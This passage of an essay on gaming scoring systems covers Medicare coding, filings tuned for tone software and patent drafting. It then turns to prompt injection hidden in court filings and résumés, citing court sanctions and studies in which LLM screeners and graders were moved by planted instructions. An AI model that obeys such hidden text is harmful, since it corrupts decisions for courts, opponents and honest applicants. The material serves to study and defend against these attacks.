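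A flat cut is a crude defence. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, so those plans lost money for being restrained, which is another form of the social burden. Eight insurers coded more than 20% above the traditional level and kept most of the gain.

CMS has had more success with changing what the formula pays for. For example, a new version, phased in from 2024 to 2026, pays the same for diabetes with and without complications, so an insurer no longer gains by finding the complication. MedPAC estimates that the new version reduced the coding gap by 2.9 percentage points in each year of the phase-in. The change matches the advice from strategic classification to put less weight on features that are easy to fake, even if the formula becomes somewhat less accurate. The new version loses some accuracy because diabetes with complications is more expensive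 to treat.

The insurers dispute the estimate. In *MedPAC*, a memo for Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for the programme, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding gap at only 1.5 to 2%. That is a fifth or less of MedPAC's 10%, but up to half of the 4% that remains after the cut, so the size of the disagreement depends on which figure is the right comparison. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, describes the industry's effort as an advocacy campaign to discredit MedPAC's findings. MedPAC says that with the available data it often cannot tell thorough records from fraudulent ones. Its figure measures the effect of the incentive, not the amount stolen.

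Audits are the only check on individual diagnoses. CMS samples an insurer's members and asks for the medical records behind each diagnosis. By the agency's own account in *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* (Ferraina, 2026), this has barely worked. Federal estimates suggest overpayments of about $17 billion a year, yet the last significant recovery came from the audit of 2007 payments. Audits for 2011 to 2013 found overpayment rates of 5 to 8%. In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down parts of the audit rule, and the government has appealed. Insurers had until 28 August 2026 to submit records for the audit of 2020 payments, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026).

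In May 2025 CMS announced that it would clear its audit backlog by hiring 2,000 coders, who translate medical notes into diagnosis codes, and giving them AI support, according to RISE's *CMS update*. In January 2026 Ferraina wrote that CMS still planned to acquire the software. Human coders will make every decision that could cost an insurer money, and the agency promises to test the tool before using it. But insurers will still choose which records the tool reads. They may submit up to two for each condition, and one valid record is enough to justify the payment. If the tool accepts some phrasings more readily than others, insurers that go through many audits will be the first to notice, and the doctors who write the notes are often their employees or contractors.

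The other 2026 measures go after the payoff or the delay:

- In January CMS proposed to ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that aren't linked to any actual care. Healthcare Dive reported a projected saving of more than $7 billion in 2027. Even so, a fact sheet from CMS (2026) expects scores to rise by 2.45% that year from the underlying trend in coding.
- In September the health department's inspector general published audits of a Humana plan and a UnitedHealthcare plan. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, puts the overpayments at almost $180 million over two years.
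- On 16 November CMS proposed new audit rules that it expects to bring in about $9 billion for each year audited, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). They belong to a wider fraud package, which would also oblige insurers to report doctors and other providers they suspect, as Vaidya (2026), in *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*, explains.

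An agency that last recovered serious money for 2007 is forecasting $9 billion a year, and I would treat the forecast with some caution.

### Company reports written for software

Companies listed in the US file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investment funds increasingly use software to read these filings, and machine downloads of them rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Much of the software measures tone, on the theory that gloomy language predicts bad results. The process resembles a contested proceeding in that a party writes text, a machine scores it and funds invest based on the score, although nobody rules on a claim.

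Early tone software counted words from a general psychology dictionary, which treated terms such as "tax" and "liability" as negative. In 2011 two finance professors, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, published a better list for financial text, and the industry adopted it. Any company could then look up which words would count against it. "Impairment" is on the list, so a company that had to write down a factory could say instead that it had reduced the factory's carrying value, which is equally true and contains no listed word.

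*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, by Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, shows that companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and cut back on language that algorithms score as negative. The study uses two events as natural experiments: the publication of a list of negative words in 2011 and the arrival in 2018 of BERT, a Google language model that interprets words in context. Better news alone would not explain why companies changed their tone when these tools appeared. The effect was stronger at companies that needed to raise money and at companies with less to fear from lawsuits. The study's model predicts both results, because companies raising money gain more from a good score and those with less to fear from lawsuits risk less by making their filings sound positive.

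This is the mildest of these cases, and the only one in which the measuring tool was itself machine learning, at least after 2018. Honest filers should make their files easier to process, and regulators have themselves pushed companies to tag their figures for computers. Choosing a gentler word is closer to gaming, but securities law forbids false and misleading statements, and "reduced the carrying value" is accurate, so the SEC has little to punish. Investors who rely on the tone score lose out, because the score is less informative once companies write with it in mind.

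### Patent applications aimed at a lenient unit

The US patent office sends each application to an art unit, a group of examiners who specialise in a subject. Some units grant far more patents than others, so an applicant benefits from describing an invention in words that send it to one of those units. Patent lawyers call this targeted drafting.

Crouch's *An Old Trick in the Patent Book* gives an example of this trick from 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell titled his application for the telephone "Improvement in Telegraphy". The US government later alleged in court that he had made it vague on purpose, and that the examiner, not realising it covered speech, never searched for earlier work on transmitting speech. Bell received his patent three weeks after filing, and it survived the litigation. The allegation concerns search as much as routing, and an application's wording still affects both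 because the office's AI search starts from the application's own text.

The modern incentive grew after 2014, when the Supreme Court decided *Alice v. CLS Bank*, a case about software that reduced the risk in financial transactions. The court held that an abstract idea does not become patentable because a computer carries it out, and that a claim built on such an idea must add an inventive concept. Examiners of business and finance software began to reject almost all applications. Mehrle reports in *Forum Shopping Within the United States Patent and Trademark Office* that, in the group that handles finance, banking and insurance, grants fell from 25% of decisions before *Alice* to about 2.6% afterwards. Other units changed little, including some with similar subjects. Two units that the office described in the same terms had grant rates of 29.8% and about 81%.

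These gaps overstate what drafting can achieve. The office's descriptions of its units are broad, and the applications in a strict unit may be worse. A proper test would send the same invention to both a strict and a lenient unit. IPWatchdog's *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair* (2020) comes closer, with an experiment on a charger for electric cars. It tried several versions of a claim in a commercial tool that predicts the art unit from the text. For two versions, one detailed and one sparse, the tool's top prediction was a unit that granted more than 81% of applications. Adding one step to the sparse version, billing the driver's account for the power, changed the prediction to the business-method units, where the grant rate was nearly 40 percentage points lower.

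An extra step makes a patent claim narrower, which normally makes it easier to grant. An applicant who leaves out the billing step therefore gets a broader claim as well as a more lenient examiner. In the model's terms, the manipulation cost is negative, and it is hard to see why a competent lawyer would include the step.

Whether the tool's predictions were accurate is a separate question, which a reader raised in the comments under the article. Other comments were mixed. A lawyer working in chemistry and biotechnology wrote that colleagues in the field had never noticed much difference between units, and that a group at another firm had called the idea "nonsense". One drafter who aims at a particular class said that examiners appreciate it because they get applications on subjects they know. Another reported copying a unit's official description into an application to get it assigned to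 that unit. Examiners could look for such copying.

Applicants who changed their wording after *Alice* are hard to count, because a steered application looks like any other. *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office* (Kesan and Wang, 2020) instead measured what happened to applicants. It found that examiners rejected more applications as ineligible in bioinformatics, business methods and software. Applicants in bioinformatics had trouble overcoming the rejections, while those in business methods and software reacted in different ways. This fits the idea that some inventions are easier to redescribe than others. A patent application for a drug test that relies on a natural correlation has to mention the correlation, but applicants can often describe payment software as messaging software.

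The office has not punished targeted drafting, and it would struggle to, since an applicant may describe an invention in any accurate terms. It has instead reduced what applicants gain from it. In 2019 it issued new guidance on eligibility, and a year later its economists reported that first-stage ineligibility rejections had become 25% less likely in the fields that *Alice* had affected. It was also changing how it assigned work. A commenter who signed as an examiner wrote under the IPWatchdog article that a new algorithm would soon match applications to individual examiners based on their past cases and backlogs. The commenter expected this to make the prediction tool useless unless the vendor reprogrammed it to target individual examiners.

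### Who knew the rule and who could check

| Case | How parties learned the rule | What the change cost | Who could check the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | The test schedule was public | Software, written once | Anyone with portable equipment and a road |
| Bank models | Banks built the models | A high entry cost, then little per loan | Supervisors, after enough loans had defaulted |
| Medicare Advantage | The payment formula is public | Staff or software to review charts | Auditors with the medical records, years later |
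| Company reports | Researchers published the word list | A few words | Any investor who reads the accounts |
| Patent drafting | Vendors sell grant rates and predictions | A few words, or less than nothing | Examiners, but the right unit is often debatable |

None of these parties needed leaked information. Most of the rules were public for good reasons, since a manufacturer or insurer has a fair claim to know how the government will judge it. Mehrle notes that the patent office, by contrast, discloses little about how it sorts applications, but outsiders could observe enough results to work out the pattern and sell it.

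Volume explains much of the rest. Volkswagen spread the cost of one piece of software over 11 million cars, and the banks spread the cost of a model over a whole loan book. Ana Prado has only one bar, so she lacks this advantage.

The authorities punished Volkswagen heavily because they could measure its emissions and prove that it had lied. In the other cases the party could usually defend each entry on its own, and the bias appeared only in the total, so a judge or official who looks at one file at a time is unlikely to see it. Economists found the banks' bias with a national loan register, and MedPAC finds the coding gap by comparing millions of patients. The licensing office might similarly compare the noise levels a consultant reports for all its clients with the complaints that follow.

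These five cases are limited evidence of how common gaming is, because they include only gaming that someone noticed. Volkswagen's software had been on American roads since the 2009 models, and it came to light because a research group happened to pay for a road test. Many facts in lawsuits and asylum claims have no independent measurement, so successful gaming there would leave no record to study.

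## Hidden instructions in court filings

Hidden text in a court filing is easier to prove than a low risk estimate or a convenient choice of patent class, because anyone with a copy of the file can extract it. Judges began to punish it in 2026. Most of the known cases come from Brazil, whose courts run AI tools on a large share of their filings. The best-documented case outside Brazil comes from Connecticut, where the court did not use AI on filings.

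### How a document turns into an instruction

A PDF or Word file stores the characters of a text along with formatting such as size, colour and position. A person sees the formatted page, but most AI tools extract only the characters, as Sagin, who chairs the Mato Grosso bar's AI committee, explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*. A judge therefore can't see white letters on a white page, but the software processes them like any other text. Some programs work from an image of the page, so their input is roughly what the judge sees, but Sagin says they are a minority.

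An LLM may follow instructions hidden in a filing because it processes the filing together with its legitimate instructions. Suppose an official asks an LLM to summarise Ana Prado's licence application. The software joins the office's standing instructions, the official's request and the text of Prado's file into one sequence, and the model produces its answer from all of it. Developers mark where the document begins and ends, and they train models to give priority to the operator's instructions. But the markers are also text, and Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, point out that nothing inside the model reliably makes it treat the document only as data. If a sentence in Prado's file reads like an order, the model may carry it out.

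Hiding instructions in a court filing is a form of prompt injection, which means placing instructions to an LLM inside material it was only meant to read. Security specialists call this kind indirect, because the attacker never uses the tool and relies on someone else to give it the document. Sagin compares it to a note slipped between the pages of a contract, telling a handwriting expert to ignore signs of forgery. A human expert would know that the note did not come from the court, but an LLM has only the text to go on. Newer models resist crude attempts better, though Sagin says none is immune.

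Brazil's National Council of Justice warned courts in *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) that a summary can look impartial and still be contaminated. Filters on a tool's output can catch a leaked password, or a phrase such as "I find for the claimant" from a tool that should only summarise. They are much less likely to detect an argument missing from a summary.

### Parauapebas, May 2026

A worker in Parauapebas, in the Amazonian state of Pará, sued his employer over three years of unregistered work, claiming R$842,500.87 in overtime, hazard pay and other sums. His lawyers' petition contained a line addressed to artificial intelligence, hidden in white type. On 12 May 2026 Judge Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Junior of the local labour court ruled on the claim and the hidden line together (case 0001062-55.2025.5.08.0130). Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino, in *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo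 da integridade processual* (2026), know of no earlier ruling by a Brazilian court that expressly addressed the practice.

Accounts differ on who found the line. The labour court TRT4 said in a statement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026), that its own tool, Galileu, detected the hidden passage, alerted the user and kept the passage out of its processing, and that the judge then examined the text himself. Sagin credits the judge, who he says noticed something odd about the document. Lerer writes in *When Text Became a Weapon* that a court clerk exposed the text by changing the font colour.

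The decision is less specific than any of these accounts. Ramos Neto and colleagues, citing its third page, report that the text came to light when the court processed the petition with Galileu, and that changing the font colour then made it readable. So the software probably flagged the passage, somebody at the court changed the colour, and the judge decided what it meant. TRT4 has an obvious interest in crediting its product, but the decision supports TRT4's account better than Sagin's.

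The lawyers' instruction was to contest the petition weakly and leave its documents unchallenged. Contesting a petition is the defendant's job, so the instruction makes most sense if the lawyers expected the employer's lawyer to paste the petition into an LLM and ask for a draft reply. The judge named two possible targets, the opponent's AI and, at least in theory, the court's own. Ramos Neto and colleagues think the lawyers were betting that some system would eventually process the text. The opponent's tool would in some ways be a better target than the court's, because no court log would record the manipulation and the weak reply would go out under the other lawyer's name.

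The hidden command made no difference here because the employer never replied or came to the hearing, so there was no defence to weaken. The judge granted part of the claim by default. He fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250, which they owe jointly to the federal government. He also reported them to the Pará bar and to the regional court's disciplinary office. The law allowed a fine of up to 20%, but he chose 10% partly because nobody had suffered concrete harm. He did not fine the client, because drafting a petition is the lawyer's job and he did not think a worker would have known how to plant such a command.

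### Rondônia, Minas Gerais and Paraíba

The state court of Rondônia (TJRO) published a technical note on manipulated documents, *Segurança de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial no contexto judiciário* (2025), six months before the Parauapebas ruling. A judge in the state later found hidden commands in a petition that could have influenced any AI used to read it. The Rondônia bar then suspended the lawyer while it investigated, as Rondônia Dinâmica reported. The bar acted on its own initiative before the judge's formal notice arrived, citing the publicity around the case. The suspension was precautionary, and the bar's council still had to confirm it. A lawyer who cannot practise for some months may lose more money than the two lawyers in Pará had to pay.

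The intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais state court (CIJMG) issued guidance to judges, *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a week before the Parauapebas ruling. The guidance treats citing a case invented by AI as negligence and hiding a command in a filing as deliberate misconduct. For hidden commands, it recommends fines and reports to the bar and to prosecutors.

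Part of the guidance conflicts with the rest. The centre tells judges never to let an AI tool weigh facts or decide the merits, and says one of the fines requires a prior warning from the judge. But it also offers them a defensive instruction for their own tools. If the AI finds an injection, the instruction has it draft a chapter condemning the party and set the fine at the maximum. A judge who signed that draft would skip the warning and punish the client for something the lawyer probably wrote. By contrast, TRT4 says Galileu only reported the technical facts and proposed nothing.

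By late May the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB) was calling hidden commands a growing practice in its *Indicação nº 61/2026* (2026). In June a judge in Sousa, in the north-eastern state of Paraíba, fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 for hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). That month the National Council of Justice advised courts to certify in the case record any hidden instruction their tools detect, so that the parties know about it, and left the penalty to each judge.

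### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

On 6 August 2026, Judge Walter Spader of the Connecticut Superior Court imposed the first known American sanction for hiding AI instructions in a court filing. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing a medical group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. In late July, after a court clerk refused one of his requests, he filed papers with tiny white text instructing any AI that reviewed them to agree with him and to treat the clerk's refusal as an error that needed correcting. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that he was trying to get AI to grant a request that a person had already refused.

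Spader found the hidden text without software. Bush and Gray write that he was going through the docket on paper when he noticed more white space than usual. He ordered Elliott to explain himself at a hearing and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid more text, including a greeting on the morning of the hearing and a link to a cartoon clip. These later messages were jokes and contained no instructions to an AI.

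No AI acted on the instruction, because the court does not use AI to review filings. Spader does use AI for other work. While writing this decision, he used Google's Gemini to translate the Parauapebas ruling and an AI feature of Westlaw, a legal database, to check his authorities, according to Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*.

Elliott said in his defence that he was auditing the court. Some orders in his case consisted of the single word "DENIED", and he said he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his pleadings. He said he had meant to put the instruction in only one filing and had copied part of it into the second by mistake. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports his argument that if the court used no AI, nobody would ever find the text, and if it did, the AI's response would prove it.

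Spader didn't believe Elliott and called it "stunning" that he had gone on hiding messages after receiving notice of the hearing. He added that a litigant worried about AI could say so in visible text, which the other side could answer. A litigant can also test whether software reads a file without asking the software to take his side. Elliott's argument about two outcomes fails as well. The court used no AI, and somebody found the text anyway. He also left out a third possible outcome, in which an AI would read the instruction, obey it without anyone noticing, and help him win a motion he should have lost.

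Judge Spader took away Elliott's right to file electronically, choosing this as the narrowest measure that would reliably work. Elliott must now bring his papers to the court in person. He disputes that this will work, since clerks scan paper filings back into the system. The case continues. In a single test of one model, 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against him. When asked about the injection, it replied that it had noticed the hidden instructions and ignored them.

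### The Supreme Court cases

Brazil's Supreme Court had its first case of hidden instructions in September. Justices Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine a lawyer who had admitted hiding the instructions and said he did it out of "anguish" (Macia, 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*). Zanin denied using AI for his votes.

On 1 October Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 for using prompt injection, according to Maia (2026), *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*. The lawyer's client was accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023, when supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed government buildings in Brasília. Band's *Moraes multa advogado de réu do 8/1 em R$ 5 mil* reported that the command was aimed at the court's own AI systems. The fine was small compared with the one in Parauapebas, perhaps because a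 criminal case has no claim value, so the fine can't be a percentage of it.

In early November, RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) described a fine for a command in small print. This may be a new case or the end of the September one. Later that month, the Superior Court of Justice, a separate court, reported at least 40 affected filings.

### What kind of wrong it is

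Neither country had a rule written for hidden instructions, so judges and officials have applied, or proposed applying, five older rules to them.

| Characterisation | Source | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-faith litigation | Brazil's civil procedure code, article 80 | Fine of up to 10% of the claim, compensation and legal fees |
| Act against the dignity of justice | Same code, article 77 | Fine of up to 20% of the claim |
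| Procedural fraud | Brazil's penal code, article 347 | Three months to two years' detention and a fine |
| Breach of the good-faith certificate | Connecticut's court rules | For the judge to decide |
| Secret communication with the court | Analogy, under the court's inherent authority | For the judge to decide |

The Parauapebas judge relied on article 77, even though its sixth paragraph exempts lawyers from the fine and leaves their discipline to the bar. The exemption exists so that judges cannot punish lawyers for defending a client too fiercely. The judge reasoned that a hidden command to an AI system is not part of defending a client, so the exemption did not apply.

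According to Ramos Neto and colleagues, Nunes, Pereira and Chalfun object that Brazilian law separates the party from the lawyer for good reason, and that an exception, even for conduct this serious, could weaken the guarantee in other cases. Ramos Neto and colleagues side with the judge, but they share the worry that judges might start to classify whatever they dislike as falling outside a lawyer's job. Under the law as written, the safer course would have been only to report the lawyer to the bar, and what happened in Rondônia suggests that this is not necessarily more lenient.

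Both courts agreed that it does not matter whether the hidden instructions work. In Parauapebas the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document. For Spader, "the wrong lies in the attempt". A rule that required success would be nearly unenforceable, because the other side would have to show what a summary would have contained without the hidden text, and few offices keep the records needed to do this.

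Spader compared hidden instructions to an *ex parte* communication, a message to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer. The comparison fits an instruction aimed at the court's software very well, but it fits Parauapebas less well, because the likelier target there was the opponent. Spader avoided this problem by treating it as wrong to deceive any reader of a filing.

Under Connecticut's rules, whoever signs a filing certifies that it is made in good faith, and that certificate covers the whole document, whoever reads it. The state's new rule on AI did not apply, because it requires people to check an AI tool's output, and Elliott had tampered with its input. Spader cited the Brazilian ruling only as an illustration. Two months earlier, in *Tov Realty v. Suarez*, the Connecticut Supreme Court had sanctioned a lawyer over invented citations, but Spader distinguished that case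 because the lawyer had been careless, while Elliott had acted deliberately.

Procedural fraud is the most serious label, but it fits least well. Article 347 punishes anyone who artificially changes the state of a place, thing or person during proceedings in order to mislead the judge or an expert. The Minas Gerais centre argues that hidden commands change the state of a document for that purpose. But a lawyer who writes a petition containing a hidden line has arguably created a document rather than altered one, and a command for the opponent's software doesn't mislead a judge or an expert. Sagin describes the use of criminal law here as disputed.

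All of these labels also require identifying who was responsible. That was easy in Parauapebas, where the lawyers had signed the petition, and in Connecticut, where the plaintiff had written the filing himself. It is harder when the hidden text is in an attached document. Bush and Gray point out that in US patent practice a third party may place material in an applicant's file, so a competitor could plant instructions there that make an examiner's tool read the application unfavourably. Someone could also hide instructions in an expert report or witness statement that a lawyer passes on without checking. In such cases, the hidden text shows that somebody tampered with the document, but not who.

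Ramos Neto and colleagues think the courts also bear some blame. They argue that if an injection works, the court must have skipped the critical review of AI output that Resolution 615/2025 requires of Brazilian judges. This is too strict, because a judge could review a contaminated summary carefully and still not notice what it leaves out.

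## Hidden text in applications: how common it is and how well it works

Hiring data is better than court cases for measuring how many people hide text in documents. Courts only learn of the filings in which somebody noticed hidden text, so their cases cannot show how common it is. Recruitment platforms store huge numbers of résumés, and researchers can search all of them, including the ones nobody suspected. Job screening also works much like a one-party proceeding, because no opponent reads the file.

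### About one résumé in a hundred

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ, which had removed names and contact details. About 83,000 come from a tool that matches applicants with jobs and date from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,000 come from the systems where employers store applications and go back to July 2019.

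The main detector works in two steps. Fixed rules first look for text that a person could not see, such as letters smaller than 4 points or almost the same colour as the page. About 2% of résumés contain such text. An LLM then reads only the flagged passages and decides whether they are an attempt to influence the screening or an accident, such as a leftover watermark. In a second, slower detector, a model compares pictures of the pages with the extracted text and looks for text that is missing from the pictures.

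The team ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand. All 100 sampled résumés that both detectors had flagged contained deliberately hidden content, as did 60 of 100 flagged only by the first detector and 41 of 85 flagged only by the second. The team found none in a sample of 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged.

Zhang and colleagues used the first detector for the full count because it is far cheaper. It flagged 2,030 résumés (1.19% of the recent set and 0.91% of the older one). They call this a lower bound because the detector misses some cases. But about 14% of its flags are false alarms, and in the hand-checked sample the estimated false alarms (110) outnumber the known misses (41). Correcting for both brings the overall rate to a little over 0.9%. The number of cases both detectors missed is unknown, because a sample of 100 résumés could easily contain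 no hidden text even if one in a hundred résumés had it. So "about 1%" is a fair summary, but "at least 1%" is slightly too strong.

*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), an article from Duke University, where one of the researchers works, reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Over the same months, the share of résumés with hidden text fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0%. For both to be true, the platform must have been handling roughly ten times as many résumés by the end, so the rise came from the larger number of applications.

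The older set shows a similar fall. The share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants heard about the trick around 2024 and then became more careful as employers began to look for it. Their explanation is plausible, but the résumés contain no evidence of motive.

### Mostly keywords, rarely instructions

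Of the flagged résumés, 90.5% in the recent set and 95.7% in the older set hide only facts or terms, with no instruction to an AI. The most common hidden content is a list of skills. Others hide job requirements copied word for word from the advertisement, an invented work history, or a professional certificate. Zhang and colleagues count all of this as prompt injection. The courts use the term more narrowly, since a list of skills doesn't tell the model to do anything. By these shares, about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contain an instruction.

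Applicants were hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly used LLMs, because older software searched résumés for words from the job advertisement. Hidden instructions are newer and mostly crude. About 60% combine several well-known tricks, and 28% simply ask for a good result. Zhang and colleagues found none of the computer-generated strings, often meaningless to people, that researchers use to steer a particular model.

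An employer who looks only for hidden commands will therefore miss nearly all hidden text. The team tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden content. Prompt Guard found 5 and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but more than 99% of its alarms were false. Once software has extracted the text, a hidden list of programming languages looks the same as a visible one.

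Hidden text in a résumé, as in a court exhibit, may be someone else's work. Kingery reports a warning from Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, that some people may have used templates that already contained it. Free templates and video tutorials are easy to find. (Chen was chief AI scientist at hireEZ when the data was collected, and the company now uses both detectors in its products, so it has some interest in the problem looking common.)

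The study also did not measure whether the hidden text worked. The researchers had no record of who got an interview, and for ethical reasons they did not test hidden text on live hiring systems. At hireEZ, people make the final screening decisions.

### What one planted sentence is worth

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, researchers had an LLM rank ten synthetic résumés for one IT support job, then added a single sentence to one résumé and compared the rankings. The sentence added no new qualification. One version praised the candidate, and the other told the model to rank the candidate first. The researchers ran each set-up 100 times, in random order, on both GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a more recent open model.

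In one pool, all ten candidates had five years' experience. In the other, half had ten years' experience and half had five. The table shows the average number of places a candidate gained.

| Who has the planted sentence | Most it could gain | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
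| One of the five stronger candidates | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| One of the five weaker candidates | 7 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

The "most it could gain" column is calculated from the average starting place. Among ten equal candidates that is 5.5, so a candidate who always came first would gain 4.5 places. The other two figures assume that the model ranked the five experienced candidates on top before anyone added hidden text.

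When the sentence was an instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved candidates up nearly as far as possible in every row. A weaker candidate gained 6.5 of a possible 7 places, so someone with half the experience ended up near the top of the list. The stronger candidates gained little, mainly because they had little room to rise. For this model and an instruction, that makes it hard to accept the researchers' conclusion that injection is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored praise, but an instruction moved a candidate up about half as far as possible.

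The numbers come from one job, with years of experience as the only measure of quality. The model received plain text, so nothing was hidden, and no human looked at the rankings.

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic material, 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements from 14 fields. The models rated each candidate as no match, potential match or strong match, and an attack succeeded if the planted text moved the candidate up at least one class. The types tested included instructions, invisible keywords and invented experience, and some succeeded more than 80% of the time. The two defences tested cut attacks by 26.3% when combined, and each alone made the models reject more honest applicants.

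A candidate's rank also doesn't show the explanation the recruiter reads. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) gave three candidates for a data science job to two versions of the model Qwen 3 30B, one of which reasons step by step before it answers. The weakest candidate, whose only work experience was as a supermarket cashier, had hidden text in his CV. Both versions recommended him. The standard version invented Python skills he had not listed, which a recruiter could catch by opening the CV. The reasoning version argued that he was the best cultural fit because he was a native German speaker applying for a job in Mannheim, which was true. A recruiter who checked that recommendation against the CV would find little to correct. The case shows that this can happen, but Wirth did not measure how often it does.

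### When many applicants do it

In the pool of ten equal candidates, the gain under DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank steadily as more candidates planted the same sentence, and it was close to zero once about eight did. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gain from planted instructions followed the same pattern.

The gain from hidden text shrinks as more applicants use it, mostly because the number of places is fixed. Suppose the model always ranks applicants who planted hidden text above those who didn't. If one applicant in ten plants it, that applicant gains 4.5 places on average. If five do, each gains an average of 2.5 places. If eight do, each gains an average of 1, and if all ten do, nobody gains anything on average.

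The researchers did not measure the effect on candidates who plant nothing, but the same arithmetic gives it. One planter pushes each of the other nine down by half a place on average, and eight planters push the remaining two down by four places each. Once the trick is common, it no longer gives much advantage, but an honest applicant loses a lot by leaving it out. As with the raised cut-off in the licensing example, deserving people then have to game the rule to keep their place.

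Hiring is a long way from that point. If 1% of résumés have hidden text, about nine in every hundred pools of ten contain one such résumé, and almost none contain two. A planted instruction gains the most when it is the only one in the pool, so employers can't count on competition between cheats to solve the problem. However, most people who hide text hide keywords, and this experiment did not test how those affect rankings.

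### LLMs as graders

Screening applications is one example of using an LLM to grade a text or pick the better of two. Researchers have tested such graders many times, and their results vary widely.

The worst figures come mostly from older models. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew on 13 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, such as Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o. They added planted text to deliberately poor answers and had four of the models grade them on translation. The most effective text combined several tricks and raised the grade in 94.55% of cases. When the model had to choose between the poor answer and a good one, it failed to choose the good one 51.06% of the time. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) succeeded in 73.8% of attacks on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from 2025, and found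 open models more vulnerable than proprietary ones.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) reported very different results. The test used 300 pairs of answers in which one was better, and added text to the worse one. In one version, the text was a note to the grader claiming that someone had verified the answer. Among the pairs that each model had judged correctly without the note, the note reversed 2.3% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 5.5, 2.3% for GPT-5.6 (1.1% when it reasoned first) and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% with the note, apparently because it treated the note as a sign that the answer was bad.

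That improvement depends on the design of the test. Subramanian always put the note on the worse answer, so a model that marks down any answer with a note will be right more often. In a real file, the note could come from a bad template, and a good applicant would lose marks for it. A rival could also plant one in someone else's supporting documents to make the application fail. A model that ignores the note and grades the rest would be safer than one that marks the applicant down for it.

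The two tests differ in several ways besides the age of the models. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that Subramanian also tested, reversed 77.3% of its correct verdicts, so a small new model can be as easy to fool as an old one.

The studies also counted success differently. Li and colleagues' grading test counts text that raises an application's score from 2 to 3 out of 10 as a success, although they note that the application can still fail. Their figure for choosing between two answers is more comparable to Subramanian's, but it includes pairs that the model would have judged wrongly anyway, while Subramanian counted only correct verdicts that became wrong. Even so, the gap between 51% and 2% is probably too large for these differences alone to explain.

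Subramanian also warned every model, in its instructions, to treat the answers as data and ignore any claims about grading. When Li and colleagues added a warning, the attacks succeeded about as often as before. The newer large models seem to follow such a warning where the older ones could not, but because all of Subramanian's models had it, the test can't separate its effect from that of better training.

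Finally, Subramanian tested only three fixed texts, while a determined attacker would try many. Li and colleagues found that PAI-Judge, a commercial grading service from Alibaba, mostly resisted standard tricks but gave inflated scores to text optimised by a program. The low figures for the best models therefore apply to crude text, which is still what most decision aids face, judging by the résumés.

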